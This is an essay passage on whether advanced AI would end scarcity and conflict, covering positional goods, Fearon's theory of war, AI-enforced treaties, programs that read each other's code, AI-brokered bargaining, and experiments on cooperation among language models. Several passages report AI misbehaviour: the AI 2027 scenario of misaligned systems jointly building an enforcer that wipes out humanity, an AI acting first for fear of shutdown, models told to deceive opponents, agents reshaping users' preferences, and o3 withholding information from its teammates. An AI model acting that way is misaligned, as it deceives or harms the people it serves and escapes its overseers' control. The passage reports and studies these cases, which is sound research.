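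If people are awake for 16 hours a day, each person can receive, on average, at most 16 hours a day of other people's undivided attention. Someone who holds an audience of 100 million for an hour uses up the average daily share of more than 6 million people. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) draws on the economist Herbert Simon's observation that plentiful information makes attention scarce. A large supply of AI-made films and books would give people more to choose from but no more time to watch or read. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) adds that control would pass to whoever owned the channel or AI assistant that filters the options. That control could matter a great deal if people relied on the same assistant to choose their news.

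### How much do people care about rank?

*Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) reports that the soprano Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than the next highest-paid singer at any opera house where she performed. A house could grant that to one singer, but if two singers in the same company had such a contract, no salaries could satisfy both, however rich the house became.

Callas may have been unusual, so it matters how common her attitude is. For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Respondents were told that prices were the same in both. About half chose the lower income and the higher rank.

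Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in vacation time. Many who wanted to earn more than others were happy to take a longer vacation even if everyone else's was longer still.

Later surveys found a broadly similar pattern, though they differed somewhat on how sharp it is. In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson (2007) surveyed a representative sample in Sweden and found that relative position mattered a lot for income and cars but much less for leisure and car safety. Francisco Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found a weaker contrast in Costa Rica, where respondents also cared about relative position in vacations and insurance, and about the absolute quality of their cars and housing.

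These choices were hypothetical, and it is easier to give up an imaginary $50,000 than a real one. The Harvard respondents may also have doubted the instruction about prices. If everyone else earned twice as much as they did, they could reasonably expect richer bidders to get the best houses. Some of them may therefore have wanted a higher rank for what it would let them buy, and we cannot tell from the survey whether they also wanted to be ahead for its own sake.

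Even taken literally, the answers don't suggest that people would reject abundance. Suppose a person's wellbeing is ln(own income) + w × ln(own income / others' income), where w is the weight given to rank. This person prefers the $50,000 world if w is above 0.5. Now suppose they can either keep today's income and be equal with others, or have 1,000 times as much while everyone else has 2,000 times as much. They would prefer today's income only if w were above about 10, and few people are likely to care about rank that much.

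Rank has more effect on how people divide the gains. If the winner of a fight would leave the loser a tenth of the stock, a party with logarithmic preferences and no interest in rank needs a 73 percent chance of victory to prefer fighting, as calculated earlier. With w at 0.5, the threshold falls to 62 percent, and it approaches 50 as w increases. A concern for rank too weak to make anyone refuse abundance could therefore still make a fight over it more attractive. Lebow's evidence that standing motivated many wars suggests that governments can care a great deal about rank.

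### Tyssedal on AI and abundance

In *The Mirage of Abundance* (Journal of Social Philosophy, 2026), the University of Bergen philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal applies Hirsch's ideas directly to AI. According to the abstract, he rejects the idea that powerful AI will create abundance and so help to secure social harmony. He argues that this vision of abundance is false, like every earlier one, because growth has several kinds of limit. He concludes that conflicts of interest and incentives to misuse AI will persist in societies with powerful AI.

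His 2025 paper explains the account of scarcity behind this argument. All economic goods are scarce in the sense that demand exceeds supply. With ordinary goods this is temporary, because better technology keeps increasing the supply. Physical scarcity lasts because nature limits the supply, as it does for old paintings and unspoiled landscapes. Social scarcity arises when a good, such as a status symbol, loses value as more people have it, or when crowding spoils something people enjoy for its own sake. A good can be finite without being scarce (there is only so much air, but enough for everyone to breathe).

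AI can keep increasing the supply of ordinary goods, but it cannot give everyone an original Rembrandt or an above-average position. On Hirsch's account of growth, people will want such things more once they have everything else. Tyssedal, who is currently studying conflicts over such goods, also includes urban housing, attractive jobs and high status among them.

The argument is a convincing objection to Musk's prediction that everyone will be able to have whatever they want, but a less convincing reason to expect dangerous conflict. Competing for a painting gives somebody a reason to misuse AI, but perhaps only a weak one, and most people who lose an auction accept the result. The incentive is much stronger when the scarce good is political office or control of a country. Abundance could also contribute to harmony without guaranteeing it, because a society that no longer quarrelled over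 food and medicine might be calmer even if its members still competed for lakeside houses.

Hirsch expected growth to bring back bitter conflict over distribution, but the encyclopedia entry *positional economy* notes that critics have challenged his pessimism. People in rich countries compete for good schools and desirable neighbourhoods mostly through money, exams and planning disputes. Tyssedal's conclusion that competition will continue is therefore better supported than any claim about how violent it will be.

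### Ways out of the competition

People could compete for status in many areas instead of one. A poor chess player may be the best baker in the village, and chess players and bakers can each think their own skill matters more. If 100 people form a single group, only one can be first. If each of them belongs to ten groups of ten people, there are 100 groups and therefore enough first places for everyone to be the best at something. Small groups and varied interests could therefore satisfy much of the desire for esteem, and AI might help people find a suitable group.

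Separate status ladders do less to ease competition if people also rank the ladders. A village baking champion may know that the world chess champion is more famous. According to Plutarch, Julius Caesar said he would rather be first in a small village than second in Rome, but he went on to seek first place in Rome. Separate ladders also don't determine who gets something that people on all of them want. For example, the presidents of different clubs may still compete for control of the one government they share.

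Virtual substitutes would make scarcity matter less for goods that people enjoy for their own qualities. Someone who wants to look at mountains might be happy with a simulation they could not tell from the real thing. Tyssedal argues that a fixed supply matters little in practice when good substitutes are available, so a convincing simulation could end the competition for a view without adding any mountains. A simulation would do less for a collector who wanted the original painting, or for a person who wanted to be somewhere that others could not go.

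AI could also supply attention and affection. *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* discusses personalised recreations of real people, which would let a person be available in many places at once. A famous teacher's duplicate could answer every student, and for someone who only wants the explanation, this might be as good as the teacher. But the article considers the common view that scarcity makes a life, or parts of it, more valuable. A student who wants to impress the teacher may get little satisfaction from impressing a copy. Love is harder to replace because people often want a particular person to love them, and a machine built to love them on request would not have chosen them. A duplicate that was conscious and free to choose might refuse them, as the original person might.

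In Bostrom's plastic world, people could remove the desire for rank instead of trying to satisfy it. If everyone did so, status symbols would lose their purpose and Callas would accept the same fee as her colleagues. People would still compete for the lakeside houses, since they can enjoy a lake without comparing themselves with anyone. To end that competition, they would also have to remove or weaken their love of lakes, and many would see that as a loss.

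Giving up ambition is also risky if others keep theirs. The LessWrong commenter agrees with the post that humans who want things will always have more than humans who don't. This may not matter for medals, but an ambitious minority could also more easily take control of a country whose other citizens no longer minded being ruled. Citizens would be safer if they all edited out their ambition together, or if they kept enough of it to resist. If a government required the change, citizens would have to trust it with extraordinary power over their minds.

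A milder solution is for people to keep their desires but agree to compete less. If every family spent half as much on impressing its neighbours, their ranking could stay the same and they would all have money left for other things. Frank's analysis of such spending is one basis for proposals to tax consumption. Hirsch also thought coordination could prevent much of the waste.

However, agreement would not increase the supply of scarce goods. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If everyone agrees to get the same education, nobody wastes years on extra degrees, but there are still only three jobs. The group needs another way to choose, such as a lottery, and the people who did worst under the old rule may do no better under the new one.

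Taking turns would work well for some places. If a beach can hold 1,000 visitors a day without becoming crowded, it would take almost 22,000 years for 8 billion people to visit once each. That schedule would be useless to people with ordinary lifespans but might be acceptable to people who expected to live for a million years, so longer lives could relieve a scarcity that more production would not. Taking turns would not help someone who wanted to live on the beach.

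A title that everyone holds in turn is a poor substitute for rank because it confers little distinction. Political power can rotate, as it does after elections, but each holder must be willing to give it up when their turn ends. An agreement to stop competing for power therefore works only if people can trust one another to keep it.

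## Could superintelligence remove the causes of war and failed agreements?

Superintelligence could probably prevent wars that start because somebody misjudged who would win. It would have more trouble preventing wars that start because a state has good reason to keep a secret, or because nobody can hold a stronger state to its promises. These causes come from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer to agree on its likely result without fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway, assuming that leaders reason perfectly and share in the harm war does. If war can still happen under those assumptions, better reasoning alone will not end it.

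Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A war would destroy resources worth 10 on each side, and each has an even chance of winning the whole territory. The expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 for each side, so both do better with any split that gives A between 40 and 60. The range is 20 wide because the war would destroy 20 in total.

Fearon shows that such a range always exists if war is costly, the stakes can be divided, both states know the true odds and neither likes gambling for its own sake. He considers three reasons states might still fight. They may have private information they prefer to hide or distort, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

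### Secrets and bluffs

Overconfidence on both sides can eliminate the range of deals that both would accept. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. If A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and B puts its own at 60, A will demand at least 60 and B at least 50, which is more than there is to share. Their estimates add up to 130 percent, and the excess of 30 is more than the combined war costs of 20. If war cost each side 20, A would accept 50 and B would accept 40, so they could still settle.

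Two governments can disagree about who would win a war because war is complicated and their analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. AI that forecast wars accurately could remove much of this disagreement. Fearon suspects that such errors matter more than secrets about military strength, so the gain might be large. If secrets were the main cause of disagreement, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis would often conclude that their rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this.

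But some secrets do matter. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance of winning if they attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining its plans in full might have ruined those plans.

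A neutral AI might get around this problem by examining both sides' plans, reporting only the odds and deleting the rest. Both governments would have to trust it, and each would need assurance that the other had shown it everything. The odds alone could also reveal information. If Russia had learned that it had only an even chance of winning, it would have known that Japan had a hidden advantage and started looking for it.

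States also hide how much they would mind a war. Suppose A and B agree that the odds are even, but A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 5 or 30. If A demands 55, B will accept in either case. If A demands 80, B will accept only if its cost is 30, and otherwise A gets a war worth 40. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 on average, which is more than 55, so A runs a 50 percent risk of war without making any mistake.

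B can't prevent this by announcing that war would do it little harm, because it would say so even if it weren't true. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had expected some bluster and discounted the warning. States can make their warnings more credible by mobilising troops or staking their reputations, but these steps can cause a war.

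AI might help A estimate B's costs, but B would presumably use AI to conceal them. Fearon cites a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and seller who each know only their own valuation. If a sale may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. The proof already assumes that both are perfectly rational, so greater intelligence would not help them, but a reliable way to check each other's claims would.

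### When power is about to shift

Even if A and B know everything about each other, they may fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose they have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and war still costs each side 10. B has an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, A can offer it as little as 10 next year, because war will then be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. Even if A hands over the entire 100 this year, B will end up with 110, so it attacks now.

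Both states would prefer a deal that gave B 80 each year. B would get 160 in total, and A would get 40 instead of the 30 it can expect from war. But next year A will be able to take 90, and it cannot commit today to settling for 20.

In Fearon's full model, the states repeat the division every year indefinitely, and a much smaller shift can cause a war. Suppose the two states are evenly matched today and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before. By his formula, B should attack if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 56 percent. A more destructive war would still deter B. With 100 to divide each year, B would keep the peace if war cost it more than 40, and a nuclear war would cost far more than that.

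Better forecasts could make this problem worse. A state that only suspects it will fall behind may wait, but one that receives a precise and credible forecast of its decline has a reason to attack while it can. Monitoring would not solve the problem either. B would see next year that A had broken the agreement, but by then B would be too weak to do much about it.

A rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. In the era of balance-of-power politics, European powers that took territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. AI might be simpler to share than land because software is easy to copy. A state with a breakthrough could give its rival the same system, but it would give up its lead and might fear what the rival would do with the system.

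Concessions can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Advanced computer chips may pose the same problem, since a state that gives some up in a settlement would be weaker in the next negotiation.

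A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins 65 percent of the time. Each could expect 65 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack, so each would need at least 55 to keep the peace, but again there is only 100 to share. If the attacker won 55 percent of the time, a deal would be possible, but the range of shares both states would accept would shrink to between 45 and 55.

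Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. Before 1914, the European powers believed that striking first gave an advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it mostly makes the other problems harder to solve by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his theory to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

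### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon accepts that such a prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he finds this less convincing than the other explanations because states can pay each other, link several disputes together, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts between families. In 1870, a dispute over the Spanish throne led to war between France and Prussia. Alternating kings would have been a possible compromise, but custom and domestic politics made it unthinkable.

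Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for a throne worth 100. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 50 to each, which is better than a war worth 40. But the loser gets nothing and could still expect 40 from war, so it will fight unless something holds it to the result. AI could devise better compromises and run a lottery that nobody could rig, but the loser would still have to be willing, or forced, to accept the result.

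### Treaties enforced by AI

An AI system that could force both states to keep their promises would solve most of these problems. In the two-year example, A could agree to give B 80 each year, and the system would make sure it did. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a system. In the darker of its two endings, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a peace treaty between the two countries. The treaty serves the AI systems' interests, and Consensus-1 eventually wipes out humanity.

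The story illustrates how much the two governments would have to verify, though it isn't evidence that such events would happen. An enforcer strong enough to restrain both governments could also rule them, so each would need to know that it was not secretly loyal to the other side and had no aims of its own. They might be unable to check this if they designed it with the help of AI systems they did not fully understand.

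The handover could be dangerous too, because whichever state gave up control of its weapons first would be weaker until the other followed. Handing over control in small steps would help. Suppose A and B have agreed to share the 100 equally. A gains by attacking halfway through the handover only if its chance of winning has risen above 60 percent, since a war would then be worth more than 50 to it. If they take turns giving up small parts of their forces, they can avoid giving either side that opportunity. Fearon similarly thinks strategic territory can cause war only if the smallest possible transfer produces a sudden large change in the odds. But a breakthrough in AI could produce such a change during the handover.

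### Programs that read each other's code

Two parties might not need an enforcer if each could see exactly how the other would decide. Suppose two states must each choose to arm or disarm. If both disarm, each gets 3, and if both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a state gets more by arming, so both arm and each gets 1. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

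Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes games in which players choose computer programs to decide for them, and each program can read the other before acting. Suppose both states submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, disarm; otherwise, arm." The programs match, so both states disarm and get 3. If one state switches to a program with different wording, the other will arm and the state that switched will get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching.

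This solution is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing will arm against each other if their code differs by even a comma. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a more flexible one in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will disarm when facing it. FairBot disarms if it finds a proof and arms otherwise.

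Two FairBots will both disarm, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If the statement "both FairBots disarm" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and disarm, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots find the proof and disarm.

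FairBot can disarm when facing many programs that look nothing like it, and if its logic is sound, no opponent can trick it into disarming alone. But openness does not protect a program that disarms unconditionally. PrudentBot, which the paper also describes, cooperates with FairBot but takes advantage of such a program.

These results assume that each player sees the program that will make the decision. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, or keep a second army outside the program's control. It could also let the program negotiate and then overrule it. Modern AI systems are harder to check than FairBot because they consist of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Superintelligence might find ways to build powerful systems that allow such proofs, but governments would still have to check the hardware and the people running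 it.

Letting both sides read each other's code also doesn't determine which deal they will make. A's program could disarm two times in three if B's program always disarms, and arm every time if it doesn't. If B complies, A would average 3.67 and B would average 2. B would resent this, but 2 is still better than the 1 it would get if both armed.

### Races to commit and stronger threats

Being able to make binding commitments gives each side a reason to commit first. In the original dispute, both sides prefer any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 to war. If A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 59, B does best to accept 41. But if B makes the same commitment at the same moment, they demand a total of 118 when only 100 is available, and they go to war.

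Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) that this can push parties to commit before they have thought carefully. Others can exploit a party known to adapt to their commitments, so that party may want to commit before it learns what they have done. Two superintelligent systems might see the danger and avoid it, but each would have to expect the other to hold off on committing.

B could discourage greedy demands by committing to accept a demand for 59 only half the time and to fight otherwise. A would then expect 0.5 × 59 + 0.5 × 40 = 49.5, so it would do better to ask for 50. This works well if both think an equal split is fair, but if A sincerely believes it deserves 59 and B won't concede, they may still fight.

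Credible commitments also make threats more effective. Suppose A could carry out a cyberattack that would cost B 40 and A 10, with no benefit to A. Today B can ignore the threat because A would lose by acting on it. If A could install a program that was certain to attack unless B paid 30, B would be better off paying. B might protect itself by committing never to pay, if A knew about this before installing the program. If both committed without knowing what the other had done, the attack would go ahead and both would lose.

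Rendall and colleagues also argue that if AI lets states make binding commitments, it will create new opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. It is therefore hard to say whether such commitments would reduce conflict overall. They would do the most good if states used them to settle disputes before anyone used them to make threats.

### The risk of war on the way

A world with well-designed treaties and trustworthy enforcers might be very peaceful, but states would first have to reach it. Rendall and colleagues think that AI might reduce misperception and help monitor arms control, but they also find several ways a race to build AI could make war more likely. Most of these worsen the problems that Fearon describes.

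AI power is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both could expect to win a war. One might also have secretly hacked the other's computer networks, so that the victim entered a crisis without knowing how weak it was. AI-generated propaganda and deception, some of it from third parties, could add to the confusion.

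Automated weapons would speed up a crisis, so governments might have very little time to resolve it. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they will keep humans involved in launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all of them would do so. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. The superpowers gradually developed ways to manage nuclear crises during the Cold War, but nobody has yet developed equivalents for AI more advanced than its makers.

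A fast improvement in one country's AI could shift the balance of power and tempt a rival to launch a preventive attack. Nuclear weapons would discourage such an attack, but Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Conflict over Taiwan is a more familiar danger, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Humans and AI systems might also face a commitment problem. If people feared that an AI was about to escape their control, and the AI expected them to shut it down, each could have a reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate.

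Rendall and colleagues offer these as possibilities, and say that the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict. The timing is the most worrying part of their argument, because the dangers could easily arrive before an AI-enforced peace. AI that is powerful, poorly understood and improving quickly would be enough to create the dangers, whereas the peace would require systems that rival governments could inspect and trust.

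### Cheap bargaining in everyday life

AI is more likely to help resolve disputes inside a country, where courts can enforce agreements. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a factory and its neighbours could settle a pollution dispute by private agreement. But the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. These transaction costs often exceed the value of a deal, so governments impose general rules instead.

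Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent would charge diesel trucks a fee to drive past. A truck's agent would pay the fee or choose another route, whichever was cheaper, and a neighbour in labour could drive to hospital without paying. Ten thousand residents' agents could band together almost instantly and set a price for accepting a factory's pollution.

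Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly envisions agents that negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes plans for a village experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which personal agents would propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Success would be encouraging, but people who choose to join such a village probably have fewer serious conflicts than people in a typical town.

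Krier recognises that one stubborn resident could demand an absurd sum to let a building go ahead. He suggests that homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into a single offer to the developer. Everyone would get the same price, so in his view nobody would gain by overstating their minimum. That seems too optimistic, because if the price must satisfy everybody, the owner with the highest minimum sets it and could gain by overstating that minimum slightly.

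A commenter on the essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because a person's willingness to bear them shows how much they want something. AI has already made it trivial to send customised job applications in bulk, which makes it harder for employers to find the right people. The states in Fearon's argument have a similar problem, since a warning is hard to believe when giving it requires no sacrifice.

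In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a transaction is not valuable to society merely because it is frictionless. What people will pay depends on what they can afford. Suppose a company would save $100 a month by sending trucks down a family's street. The family would demand $200 a month to accept the trucks, but has only $20 a month to spare. If the family has a right to clean air, the company will take another route, because the street would cost it more than it saves. If the company has a right to use the street, the family can't afford the $100 a month it would take to divert the trucks. Bargaining is free in both cases, but the family gets clean air only if it starts with the right to it.

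Krier concedes much of this. He calls the choice of initial rights a constitutional question and notes that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He would leave the choice to democratic politics, settle some community questions by equal votes, and have governments give people vouchers for AI agents. Vouchers would give poor people a better negotiator, but they would still have little money to bargain with. A more equal distribution of wealth would help more, but easier bargaining does not produce one. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which also hopes for this kind of bargaining, notes that Coase's theorem alone does not address fairness.

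Ruan also doubts that an agent's idea of what its user wants would always be a good guide to the user's welfare. An AI system can shape the preferences it serves, for example by learning which emotions keep a person engaged, and it may gradually make the person less able to reconsider their goals. Krier expects competition to solve this, because people could easily leave an agent that served them badly. That should work for an agent that overpays for groceries. It is less likely to work if the agent has changed what its user wants, because the user may be satisfied and see no reason to leave.

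Even in Krier's account, agents depend on a state to enforce their contracts and to stop people who have no interest in bargaining, such as a terrorist with a pathogen. He admits that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse this power later, but hopes that public records and automated audits would help deter abuse. They might do so as long as rulers still have something to fear from the people who read the records and audits.

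## Do more capable AI systems cooperate better?

More capable AI systems are usually better at working out which choices serve their goals, but whether this leads them to cooperate depends on the situation. In experiments, stronger language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were better at preserving a resource that every player needed. But several recent models almost always took advantage of their partners when researchers told them to maximise their own score in a single round. So intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the cooperation that a solved world would need.

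### Trained alone, used together

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) blame poor cooperation on the way developers build AI. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, adjust it against a fixed measure of good answers and grade it on fixed tests, none of which react to what the system does. Once the system is in use, people, companies and other AI systems respond to it, and the world changes. The researchers call this way of building AI solipsistic because it treats the system as the only agent in the world.

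In one hypothetical scenario, set on a Friday evening in 2027, three competing AI reservation services in San Francisco have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. Hundreds of people cannot get a table while fully booked restaurants have empty seats, even though every system has performed its own task well.

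Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing alone. Suppose two booking services each seat 80 customers if both are honest and 50 if both make phantom bookings. If only one cheats, it seats 70 because restaurants penalise it, and the honest service seats 40. Each service does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where both are honest and one where both cheat. Once both cheat, a system that only looks for its own best reply will keep cheating, however clever it is. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches the better equilibrium, and they don't think a system can learn it as one more task.

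They also think more capability can make the problem worse. If a weak system exploits a habit of its users or rivals, the effect may be too small to prompt a response. A stronger system exploits the habit more fully and gives everyone else a stronger reason to change. AI systems can also adapt within days, while laws and customs may take years to catch up.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might not be able to predict how everyone would react, because its arrival would create situations without precedent in its data and people would change their behaviour in response to its predictions. Even with perfect predictions, they argue, an AI that imposed the best outcome would deny people the chance to contest it. These are good reasons to doubt perfect foresight, but cooperation rarely requires it. The two booking services would only have to notice that both could seat 80 customers,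 and agree to stop cheating.

The paper's claim covers only superintelligence built by one method, so it is narrower than the title suggests. In the limiting case it describes, a system can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. Such a system would cooperate badly almost by definition. The paper recommends that developers instead train and test AI among agents that adapt to it.

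### Sharing a lake

Stronger models did better in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Starting from a full lake, the five copies can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 15, the next month starts with only 50 tons, and trying to repeat the catch would empty the lake.

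The researchers ran each model 15 times, with five runs each for the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. GPT-4o preserved the resource for the full 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 in one. Most of the other models never did, and the smallest typically exhausted the resource in the first month.

Even a selfish fisherman wants fish to catch next month, so some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than successful selfishness. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents also sustained the resource for longer. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 percent, and prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone took too much also helped. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt included the sustainable amount, so the agents had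 less to calculate themselves.

The best groups were still easy to disrupt. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, but on average each agent's total gain nearly halved.

### When it pays to let others contribute

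A public-goods game gives each player a stronger reason to be selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven. If all of them gave everything, each got back 32 tokens, but an agent that gave nothing while the other six gave everything ended up with about 47. Agents could choose to play in a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

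The prompt explained the game's rules without setting a goal. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did in the human experiment that the researchers based the game on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave only 5.4 tokens, and in one explanation it wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

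More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The average for o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting to 12.6 at its high one, although the high setting had only one run. Its payoffs were lower at the high setting, where punishments were more common relative to rewards. Developers also trained the reasoning models differently from the others, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the selfishness.

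Newer models may not need to reason at length to behave selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told each to maximise its own points. In single-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model defected almost every time, and Gemini did so with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

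The models were told only to score points. A player with that aim should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the newer models were following their instructions more competently. The result doesn't show what they would do for a user who asked them to be fair.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to give selfish players reasons to cooperate. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In another, they met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved. Players could also hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign contracts to pay one another depending on what they did.

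In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If a contract makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models scored best.

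| Rule | All six models | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, no extra rule | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| New partners with visible records | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

(A model can score above 1 under contracts because they move points between players.)

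Without extra rules, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model, but it was much worse than Gemini at using mediators and contracts. This is the best evidence here that capability can help cooperation, because the newer models often recognised that it was now in their own interest to cooperate. They used reputation less well. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

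The experiment also guaranteed that every mediator followed its plan and every player paid what it owed, which rival governments could not take for granted.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how AI players behave when they can read each other's programs. The model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played on its behalf, and after each match it could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff by any means, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

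The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents, but being able to read the code wasn't enough for honest agents to win out. In a simulation where successful types spread, honest and deceptive populations could both last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Purely self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game, where players can gain a point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two.

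After the first match, the programs relied less on reading their opponents' code and more on how those opponents had played. Similarly, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that the top finishers in a 2013 tournament for human programmers ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Stronger models might analyse code better. In a separate test, the reasoning model o4-mini correctly judged whether a program would always cooperate with a cooperative partner about 88 percent of the time, more often than weaker models did. A 12 percent error rate would still alarm a government deciding whether to disarm.

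### Failing to help when help is free

Some AI systems fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by refusing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of the same model, which needed pieces from each other to complete their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece and kept their own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as agents playing perfectly would have. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent.

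To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15 percent, apparently because it withheld information. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem.

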